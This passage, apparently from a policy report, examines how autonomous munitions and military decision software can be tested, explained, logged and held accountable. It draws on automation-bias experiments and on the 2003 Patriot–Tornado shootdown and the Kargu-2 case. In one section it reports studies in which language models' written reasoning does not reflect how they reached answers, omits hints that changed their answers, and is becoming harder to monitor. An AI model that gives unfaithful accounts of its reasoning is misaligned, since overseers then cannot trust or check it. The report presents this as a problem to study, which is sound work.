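If each munition costs $100,000, then 3,000 live shots would cost $300 million. A firm will be tempted to fly dummy warheads or feed recorded images to the network instead, which is much cheaper but tests less of the weapon.

The 95% means that if the error rate were above 1%, testers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains for self-driving cars. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 1%. To calculate how probable a given error rate is, an assessor has to start with a view of which rates were likely before the tests, and a firm with an optimistic starting view can draw a reassuring conclusion from very few trials. The paper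 proposes asking the assessor only for beliefs she can defend, then calculating with the starting view that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence. That seems the right approach for a government buying weapons from the people who tested them.

It is also hard to prove that a weapon fails more often than its makers promised. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a single failure shows only that failure is possible. Suppose the army promised no more than one wrong attack in 1,000, and investigators see three in 1,000 trials. A munition with a true rate of exactly one in 1,000 would still produce three or more wrong attacks about 8% of the time. From a single attack that kills an ambulance crew, a court can infer little about the rate.

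A firm can also get a clean test record by setting the munition to attack only rarely. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that we may assume developers have already tuned their systems to pass. If the munition attacks only when the network's confidence score is at least 99.9%, it may never attack the wrong vehicle simply because it hardly ever attacks. A trial report should therefore give the number of real launchers the munition failed to attack, and the army has to use the same setting in the field.

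The calculation depends heavily on the trials being independent. Suppose the firm flew thirty trials at each of ten desert sites, and whether the munition makes a mistake depends entirely on the site. The firm then has ten independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials.) Real trials fall somewhere between this case and full independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out cautious bounds for such cases, with applications to nuclear plant protection systems and self-driving cars.

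### When the battlefield differs from the trials

The bound covers only conditions like those of the trials. Suppose the munition attacks 30% of the civilian vehicles it sees with long loads on their roofs and never makes any other mistake. Trials in a desert where nobody carries such loads will show no mistakes, whether there are 300 of them or three million. But the munition will attack 0.6% of the civilian vehicles it inspects over farmland where one in fifty carries such a load. If a hundred of them pass beneath it, the chance that it attacks at least one is about 45%.

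In this example, ten trials with ladders and tubes would have had a 97% chance of exposing the fault. Choosing the right trials can matter far more than flying thousands of them. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, so a reviewer could ask how many of the 300 trials involved a vehicle with something on its roof. If thirty did, the bound for those vehicles is about 10%, and if none did, there is no bound.

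Reviewers should also ask how hard anyone looked for mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that, in studies of medicines, "zero events detected" may reflect a poor method of detection. If the firm's observers recorded only what the munition finally hit, they would have missed the times it started to dive on a water tanker and turned away.

With ordinary software, an engineer can often infer from the cases she tested how it will behave in the ones in between. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) explains that this is harder with neural networks because a small change in the input can change the output chaotically, and usually no theory guarantees otherwise. Retraining adds to the problem because it can make earlier test results unusable. A firm that can fly 100 trials a week and retrains every three weeks has to start its count again after every 300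 trials. Unless it has good grounds for carrying over old results, it can never support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

No programme of trials will catch every failure. When UNIDIR announced a 2021 study of military data, it warned that conflict makes good data hard to collect, and quoted Holland Michel as saying that autonomous systems have failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Spazian and her co-authors see a paradox for accountability here, since nobody could anticipate the particular fault, yet everyone knows that these systems fail. The rule of three makes part of this risk foreseeable. An army that fields a munition after 300 trials without a failure has accepted that up to one attack in a hundred may go wrong, whether or not it can predict which. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* gives the state the task of judging whether a weapon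 is legally and ethically acceptable, so the state should decide whether to accept that risk, rather than leave the commander to discover it.

Decision-support software is becoming harder to test than munitions. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices, identified eight assumptions that testers usually make, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight. For example, testers assume that they know the system's inputs in advance and that repeated trials are independent, but an agent chooses its own sources as it works, and each step affects the next.

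A scenario from Richard and colleagues shows how sampling can go wrong. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and reassigning the unit that screens the main force, an hour before the main force moves. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "unit reassignments" and might check only the harmless one. Richard and colleagues conclude that nobody can now support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims as their methods mature, such as claims about a limited mission or about how much results vary from run to run. They also want evidence to expire under defined conditions.

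### Explanations that may not match the machine

A post-hoc explanation is added to an opaque model after it has produced its output. The simplest method for images is to cover a small patch, run the network again and see how far its score falls, then move the patch and repeat. If the launcher score drops from 94% to 31% when the patch covers the ambulance's roof tubes, but only to 92% when it covers the bonnet, the tubes seem to be the main reason for the high score. Other methods calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel, or fit a simple model that imitates the network on similar images. The result is often a heat map laid over the picture.

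A person can follow the computation of an inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a points system, without a separate explanation. For example, a vehicle could get two points for long cylinders and four for having eight wheels, lose five for a medical emblem, and become a target at six. These rules show that an ambulance with the emblem would be safe, and that a launcher could protect itself with a painted cross. But the system would usually rely on a neural network to find the wheels and the emblem in the pixels. That network remains opaque, and it is the part most likely to mistake a tube for a missile.

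Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* describes a persistent trade-off between performance and explainability. In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed that this trade-off is inevitable and urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her case is strongest for data that already comes in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, and weaker for raw images. She also argued that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and we wouldn't need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and we usually don't know where.

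Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. A heat map can look convincing without being faithful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested heat-map methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing the maps again. This erases what the network learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal. Some methods passed, but maps from others, including the popular Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture. Such a map would outline the tubes on the ambulance whether or not they had affected the network's output.

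In another common test, researchers delete the pixels that a map ranks as most important and check whether the score falls faster than when they delete pixels at random. The test is useful but imperfect, because a photograph full of holes resembles nothing in the training data, and the holes themselves may lower the score.

A large language model's written reasons may not describe how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

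Another Anthropic team, Chen and colleagues (2025), slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but in September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less reliable to monitor than its predecessor's. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would treat Astra's design as a precedent and build models whose reasoning people can't follow at all. Richard and colleagues say that even developers can't interpret the internal mechanisms of their most advanced models, so evaluators rely mainly on watching what the models do.

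These results matter for command software built on language models, but not for the munition, which recognises trucks and produces no text. If such software recommends a strike and gives good reasons, an officer can check whether the reasons are true and whether they justify the strike, but she can't assume that they are why the software recommended it.

Wood's 2024 article *Explainable AI in the military domain* is cautiously critical of demands for explainability. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the demand is irrelevant to them, and many others use AI simple enough to satisfy it trivially. For systems that really are opaque, Wood thinks explanations mainly help designers and the people who diagnose faults. They may make soldiers overconfident by suggesting that an explainable system rarely makes mistakes. (How operators actually respond to explanations is a question for experiments.)

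Unfaithful explanations are a greater risk to investigators than to soldiers, because investigators need explanations more. Investigators who accept a plausible story about roof tubes could close an inquiry when they should have looked for bad training data or enemy interference. If states adopted the explicability rule that Article 36 proposes, they would need to specify which tests of faithfulness an explanation has to pass, because otherwise a contractor could comply by attaching a heat map that had not been tested for faithfulness.

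### What a log has to contain

According to Spazian and colleagues, an assessment after an attack has to establish why the system behaved as it did and why that behavior had the effects it did. It also has to consider whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated those effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. For the munition, the record would need at least the following.

| What to record | What investigators can do with it |
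| --- | --- |
| Sensor images with times and positions, including vehicles the munition passed over | See the ambulance as it appeared to the sensors, and check for a real launcher nearby |
| The network's score for every vehicle | Tell a narrow mistake from a confident one |
| The exact version of the network and other software | Run the same software again |
| Settings, such as the search area, flight time, attack threshold and what to do if the link fails | Separate the commander's choices from the firm's defaults |
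| The operator's inputs and what her screen showed | Establish what she could have known and when she acted |
| The state of the radio link, second by second | Establish when she lost the ability to abort |

With the images, settings and software version, investigators can replay the attack. The munition's weights don't change in flight, so the network should produce nearly the same scores. Investigators can then edit the tubes out of the images. If the score falls below the threshold, the munition would probably have flown past an ambulance with nothing on its roof. They should try several edits, since a clumsy one might change the score by itself. This is still a post-hoc explanation, but it uses the real network and the real images, and a rival expert can repeat it.

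To judge whether anyone was careless, investigators also need earlier documents: the trial report, the contract, the manual and any record of what the commander's staff told her about the hospital road.

If command software has a memory, its version number is no longer enough to establish how it will behave. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next. It shows the relieving officer its earlier inferences alongside actual sightings, without marking which is which. Its behaviour has changed, but nobody has altered the software, so nothing prompts a new test. A useful log of such a system would have to preserve the contents of its memory at the time, every document it retrieved and every answer it received from other software. Investigators would also have to rerun the system many times, because these systems can give different results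 from identical inputs.

### What the explosion destroys

The munition in the ambulance case could not transmit any data after the jamming began. Unless a recorder survived the blast, the images of the ambulance, the scores and the flight path for the last twenty-two minutes are lost. The army still has the settings, the commander's inputs and nine minutes of video, and the firm should still have the network.

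That is enough for a partial reconstruction. Investigators could put the same tubes on an identical ambulance, film it from many angles at the same time of day as the strike, and run the network on the film. If the network scores the ambulance above the threshold in a fifth of the images, they have found a dangerous fault and can warn every other unit. They still can't tell whether this fault caused the strike. The munition might have been aiming at a launcher parked beside the ambulance, or a damaged sensor might have distorted the image.

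Engineers could reduce the loss with a hardened recorder, or one that the munition ejects before it dives. Armies have a reason to resist both, because the enemy may find the recorder first and learn how the weapon chooses targets. Encrypting the data would reduce that risk. An army could also fly a second drone to watch, though the same jamming might cut its link.

Other precautions cost little. The army can archive every version of the network with the mission settings for each launch, and give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the files. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files but reveals nothing about their contents. If a court later obtains the network, it can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has replaced it.

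### Who can see more, and of what

None of this evidence helps everyone equally. The table shows which obstacle each method reduces, assuming that the people named have access.

| Method | Opacity it reduces | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | The model's, in part: how often it fails in given conditions, but not why | Reviewers and commanders before a launch, and courts judging whether the launch was reasonable |
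| Post-hoc explanation | The model's, if the explanation is faithful | Engineers and investigators, and a commander only if she has a working link and time to look |
| Interpretable model | The model's, except where a neural network supplies its inputs | Anyone able to read it, before or after an attack |
| Log | The operation's, after the event | Investigators and courts, and commanders planning the next launch |

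None of these methods can help a commander during an attack if her link to the system fails, but test results and an interpretable model can help her beforehand.

Secrecy can also make good technical evidence useless to outsiders. A firm can prevent a replay by refusing to release the network, even if every image from the flight survives. States could deal with this when they buy the weapon by requiring the firm to deposit each version of the network with the government before any unit receives it.

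## Studies of people: supervising opaque systems and assigning blame

If the radio link had held and the screen had outlined the ambulance's roof tubes, an attentive commander would have aborted the attack. Experiments can suggest how attentive people are likely to be once a machine has labeled something a target. Researchers have also studied whom the public would blame if the commander let the attack go ahead.

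Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. The opposite, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgement.

### Changing an answer because the machine disagrees

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,016 adults in nine countries to say whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to study a picture in which some features were hidden. After they answered, an adviser usually gave its opinion, and they could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

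People who knew least about AI changed their answer after advice from an AI about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a tool but not to see its limits. If they are right, a one-day course on AI could make a crew more trusting than no course. But they measured people's background rather than assigning it, so some other difference between these people may explain the pattern.

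Changing an answer can be the right choice, since the advice may be correct. In this experiment the advice was correct only about half the time, whatever the instructions said about testing. Participants had no way of knowing that, and they did little better than chance themselves, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice pictures when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has a decent reason to follow an adviser described as well tested. Committing to an answer before hearing the advice may also have protected participants, whereas an officer whose screen already shows a box labelled "launcher, 94%" can't form her own view first.

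Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also no older than 25 and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
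| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

So cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to make a mistake because of the AI's advice. They were better at the task to begin with, but the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. It's less clear that military education caused the difference, because the cadets had chosen a military career and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians and well after ChatGPT's release.

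The last row of the table deserves little weight because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, although Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes about 520 rounds with advice, whether or not the AI disagreed, and the analysis includes 516. A cadet who gave the right answer, got matching advice from the AI and kept the answer would therefore be counted as rejecting good advice. The finding about wrong advice isn't affected, because it counts only people who changed their answer.

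Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description gave the cadets no true information about how often the adviser was right. The munition's maker could honestly have called it extensively tested after 300 desert trials, and an officer trained to respect testing might have trusted it more as a result.

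A system's good record can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made significantly more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has watched a munition find fifty launchers in a row is probably less likely to question the next one.

### Advice on whose lives to risk

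Targeting decisions also involve value judgements, such as how much danger to civilians an attack justifies. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians would cause the fewest deaths in total, about 4 million, while sacrificing all the soldiers would cause about 6 million.

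The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths. About half the cadets changed their choice, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human, and across the whole group the shift towards the advice was large (*r* = 0.58). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice.

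The cadets already had the death totals, so the advice added no information about the consequences. It still led many of them to change their answers, and then led most of those to change back. Some of these changes may have come from being asked the same question three times, because Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered repeatedly without advice. The dilemma was also remote from any decision a nineteen-year-old cadet will make. Even so, the result should worry anyone who treats an officer's approval as an independent check on software that recommends strikes. The officer adds little if half of those approvals would have been refusals had the software recommended against the strike.

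### When an explanation helps the wrong answer too

None of these military experiments varied how much people could see of the adviser's reasons. The closest they came was varying the description of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. The evidence on explanations themselves comes from civilian tasks.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by explanations. In every version, people relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, but in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The most aggressively persuasive explanations slowed people's decisions slightly (*η*² = 0.03).

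Other results are mixed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that in time-critical medicine, explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations in some studies and increased it in others. This may be because explanations differ in what they let people check. "Two long cylinders on the roof" sounds equally convincing whether the vehicle is a launcher or an ambulance carrying equipment tubes. An outline that draws the officer's eye to the roof, where she can see a ladder between the tubes, gives her a reason to doubt that the vehicle is a launcher. Explanations improve supervision only if those for wrong answers look worse than those for right ones, and a person or machine that writes fluently can easily make both look equally good.

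A reviewer who wants to know whether a display helps should therefore test it on the machine's mistakes. For example, officers could watch 100 recorded approaches, 20 of them towards ambulances or plumbers' vans, with the explanation on the screen for half of the officers. The reviewer would then compare how many of the 20 bad attacks each group stops, and how many of the 80 good ones it stops by mistake. In a survey, officers could rate a display as clear or trustworthy even if it led them to let more attacks kill medics.

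*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also describes systems that supply information without recommending anything. In one earlier study, crowd workers making decisions about nutrition learned more from explanations alone than from no AI support. A weapon's designers could apply this idea by showing the officer a clear picture of the vehicle first and revealing the network's label only after she has entered her own. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on research on automation bias, likewise favour designs that make people check an output for themselves. However, checking takes time, and supervisors of fast weapons have very little of it.

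### A few more seconds

*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, reports earlier findings that people rely more on an AI's suggestions when they have little time to observe before interacting with it. With enough time after the suggestion, they can evaluate it and are less likely to follow it blindly. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which had tighter deadlines and more hidden features, raised the rate at which people changed their answer after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the deadline from that of seeing less.

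Taking more time over a decision doesn't always help people resist wrong advice from an AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants made medical diagnoses with AI support, and the group that believed more depended on their answers took longer. The difference was medium-sized (*d* = 0.44, or 0.44 standard deviations between the group averages). When the stakes were low, each additional unit of time in the statistical model was associated with roughly triple the odds that people correctly relied on themselves when the advice was wrong, but also with about 40% lower odds that they correctly relied on the AI. In the high-stakes group, the benefit disappeared, because the odds ratio for correct self-reliance fell to about 1 (3.09 × 0.32).

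People with more at stake may have spent the extra time worrying instead of checking. But participants chose how long to take, and the slower ones may have taken longer because they were unsure, so we can't conclude that giving everyone more time would have had the same effects. For the commander, a longer warning before impact is useful if she can zoom in or ask someone about the hospital road, but ten more seconds of looking at the same grey shape would add little.

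### Blaming the pilot, the machine and the general

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, asked people to judge an agent that could either bomb a terrorist compound and risk killing a child or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. The agent was a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Nearly three quarters of participants were willing to judge the AI morally, but only about half were willing to judge the drone. Those who were willing applied the same standard to all three agents, and more than 80% said the agent should launch the strike.

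Yet people blamed humans and machines differently, depending on whether the agent launched or cancelled the strike. Malle and colleagues think this is because people more readily see a pilot than a machine as part of a social structure such as a chain of command. If a pilot says that his superiors approved the strike, people accept this as at least a partial justification. They seem less inclined to explain a drone's conduct by its orders, even when the orders are the same. If this explanation is right, an army that wants the public to consider the people behind a drone has to make their role visible.

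Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based an experiment on Sparrow's example of an aircraft that commits a war crime by bombing surrendering soldiers. In the experiment's scenario, a general sends the aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs the soldiers. Half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the other half that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All 307 participants, recruited online in the United States, Japan and Germany, rated how responsible the pilot and the general were on a scale from 1 to 7. The two groups judged the bombing about equally wrong but divided responsibility differently. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

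| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

So people shifted some of the blame from the pilot to the general when the pilot was a machine. They still held the machine itself morally responsible, which Sparrow had expected people to resist. Their average rating of its responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale overall and about at the midpoint in Japan. Kneer and Christen had asked separately about causal responsibility, so participants probably didn't just mean that EMEX2 dropped the bomb. But participants had read that EMEX2 made its own decisions, which encouraged them to treat it as an agent. They might not think of a munition that way if they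 read that it had mistaken roof tubes for missiles.

The average responsibility participants assigned to the pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, but half of the average in the AI version was blame for EMEX2, which no court can punish. If we count only the humans, the version with a human pilot had a guilty pilot and a partly responsible general, while the AI version had only a general, whom participants considered less responsible than Woods.

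Kneer and Christen warn that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems. But in their own results, people held the same general more responsible when he sent an autonomous machine than when he sent a human pilot. They held him less responsible only in comparison with a human who drops the bomb himself. Kneer and Christen also warn, with better support, that because people are willing to blame a machine, an army could encourage them to do so and thus draw attention away from whoever chose to use it.

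Neither of these studies varied how transparent the machine was. The participants also knew exactly what had happened, which opacity prevents in a real case. A more useful experiment would keep the ambulance strike fixed and vary what the commander could have known. In one version the manual would give the error rate over farmland. In a second nobody would have measured it, in a third the firm would have hidden it, and in a fourth the commander would have had the report but not opened it. If people blamed her equally in all four, they would be responding to the deaths and disregarding what she could have known. If they blamed the firm most in the third, they would be taking into account what each party knew, as they should according to the moral argument.

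### Support that depends on the error rate

Survey researchers have also asked what would make people accept autonomous weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, told 999 Americans about a UN-backed operation against insurgents and asked whether the commander should send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. With no other information, most preferred the remote-controlled drone. But support for the autonomous drone rose quickly when it was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target.

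Telling people that a commander would be responsible for civilian deaths made no detectable difference. This is surprising, because Rosendorf and colleagues cite a 2020 Ipsos poll in which about 53% of opponents said that such weapons would be unaccountable. Perhaps a sentence in a survey can't convince people that a commander would really face consequences. Or perhaps opponents choose accountability when a poll lists it as a reason, but actually oppose the weapons because they fear mistakes.

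A later experiment by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about targeting risks. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries, and it didn't matter whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

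These findings affect a legal argument for a ban. The Martens Clause, in the 1977 Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite hostile opinion polls as evidence of that conscience. If opinion follows error rates, a government could weaken this argument by publishing favourable test results, even if the tests were poor. Survey participants were given the risk as a fact, but in a real debate the public would hear that a munition had made no mistakes in 300 trials, and few people would ask how many of those trials took place near a farm.

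### What a ten-minute survey leaves out

Kneer and Christen excluded anyone who read the story and answered the first question in under fifteen seconds, so some of the remaining participants may have considered a war crime for only half a minute, whereas a military inquiry can last for months. Participants in the aircraft experiments had nothing to lose by answering wrongly, and the West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the survey. Trained crews know their equipment far better than these participants did, but they are also tired, frightened and used to doing things in a certain way. Horowitz and Kahn note that the Patriot accidents of 2003 were partly due to an organisational practice of defaulting to automatic settings. Experiments on individuals can't reproduce such practices, and their results could overstate or understate the danger from a real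 crew.

The aircraft experiments also tested only one kind of failure, in which a person acts on wrong advice. They couldn't show how often people miss a danger because the machine gives no warning, which is the more likely failure for someone supervising a weapon that is supposed to work by itself.

Even perfect surveys of public blame couldn't establish who deserves punishment. If they could, Kneer and Christen's results would make EMEX2 a fitting target, which hardly any philosopher believes. The philosopher John Danaher coined the term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot, but nobody is a suitable target. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) argues that the wish to punish can't justify punishing anyone in such a case, and that people should take responsibility for the wish itself, much as they might for an unconscious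 prejudice.

That seems right about punishment, and it protects the commander from becoming a scapegoat. But anger after a strike can still be a good reason to investigate. Even if the medics' families blame the wrong person, they may be right that someone should have tested the munition over farmland.

### Eleven interviews in the Dutch army

Interviews can reveal things that surveys leave out, such as procedures and working habits, but they can't measure effects. For *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) interviewed eleven people with operational, legal and technical roles in the Dutch military and analysed three policy documents. The study is a master's thesis at Radboud University and covers only one country, so it is better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

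Schipper used the interviews to assess the comprehensive human oversight framework, a scheme for finding places where human control over a weapon is missing. It divides oversight into three layers: governance, the interaction between people and technology, and the technology itself. Each layer covers the periods before, during and after a weapon's use, which gives nine places to look. In the ambulance case, these would include the desert trials before the launch, the jamming during the attack and the lost flight data afterwards.

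The interviews and documents showed that the law of war and clear lines of responsibility were built into the army's culture. Schipper still found three weak points: thorough legal reviews of autonomous weapons before use may not be feasible, commanders might delegate targeting steps that the weapons can't reliably perform within the law, and accountability erodes in reviews after use. The framework was good for locating such gaps but included no guidance on closing them. It also had no record of practical military use, so the interviewees could say whether it made sense to them but not whether it had ever prevented a bad strike.

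Schipper therefore considered adding a second scheme, the Glassbox framework, which turns general principles into behaviour that auditors can observe without looking inside the model. An auditor can check, for example, whether a munition stayed inside its rectangle and stopped searching after forty minutes. Writing a test for proportionality would be much harder, because the value of destroying a particular launcher can change from one day to the next.

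## What investigators could establish after real uses

Investigators of a real attack have only the evidence that survived and whatever the system's owners will show them, whereas we can assume any evidence we like for the hypothetical ambulance strike. To make the cases below easier to compare, we ask the same questions about each: what the system did, who could have stopped it, what record existed, who saw the record, and who was held accountable for the result. Some cases involve weapons that may have found their own targets, and others involve software that only advised the people who chose the targets.

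### A British jet and an American battery

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's screen showed it heading straight for the Patriot crew. The battery sent a signal to the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have replied automatically but did not. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence.

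The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, explains why the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The classification criteria were very broad because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Finding the problem did not require interpreting a neural network, and an engineer who read the criteria with a landing jet in mind could have found it before the war.

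The board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode". Here "autonomous" meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, while its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew, not the machine, decided to fire, so in this engagement the Patriot was closer to a decision-support system than to an autonomous weapon.

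Without that equipment, the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought they would otherwise have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Poor communication with other people therefore contributed to the deaths, but the crew could still have held their fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. They had about a minute, and the army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. According to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal, the operators were also newly trained. They were watching up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which must have increased their trust in the system.

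The RAF board had unusually good evidence. It examined the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage and read statements from British and American witnesses. It also worked in parallel with US Army investigators, and acknowledged that it couldn't have formed such an accurate picture without their help.

Even so, the board could only infer that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't display. The ground crew had checked the IFF before the flight and found it working. The board also found that the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, and counted this as a contributory factor. But if the Tornado's equipment had no power, it presumably couldn't have replied in that mode either.

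The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The published summary lists eight contributory factors, most of which concern rules, training, planning and equipment, and does not attribute blame to any individual. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and put the summary in the House of Commons library. This is accountability of a sort, since a government explained the deaths to its own legislature. But the decision was American, and the British government had no authority over the army that made it. One recommendation was merely for British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that the weakness of IFF between coalition aircraft and Patriots remained a "chink in our armour".

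A British inquiry also waited for an American report. Less than a week after the Tornado's loss, a US A-10 aircraft attacked a British combat vehicle by mistake, killing one soldier and wounding four. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that the British military police finished their investigation in October 2003, but officials delayed the board of inquiry until the American report was available.

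A Patriot battery shot down a second allied aircraft that spring, killing the US Navy pilot Nathan White as he returned to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Register (2004) discussed his death alongside the Tornado report. White and the battery's crew served the same country, so no foreign government had lost anyone whose death it could ask about. The Tornado inquiry shows what investigators can do when they have a readable system, a surviving recorder and a cooperative ally, but few victims of military errors have all three.

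### One paragraph about Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" against Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel added that the users had programmed these weapons to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Within a few months, news outlets were suggesting that a robot had hunted people by itself for the first time.

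The panel's text supports much less than that. A weapon that doesn't need a link to its operator may still have one, and the operator may use that link to pick the target. The passage describes no particular attack by a Kargu-2, gives no date for one and identifies no victim. The sentence about programming has no footnote, although others in the same paragraph do.

The claim about casualties seems to rest on a misreading. A 2021 article in The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reported the panel as saying that Haftar's troops "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's text, the sentence before this phrase ends with the Pantsir, a Russian-made air-defence system. The phrase continues "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", which describes how a sensor is used and makes no sense for soldiers, so the casualties were air-defence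 vehicles. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel doesn't say for certain that these systems killed anyone.

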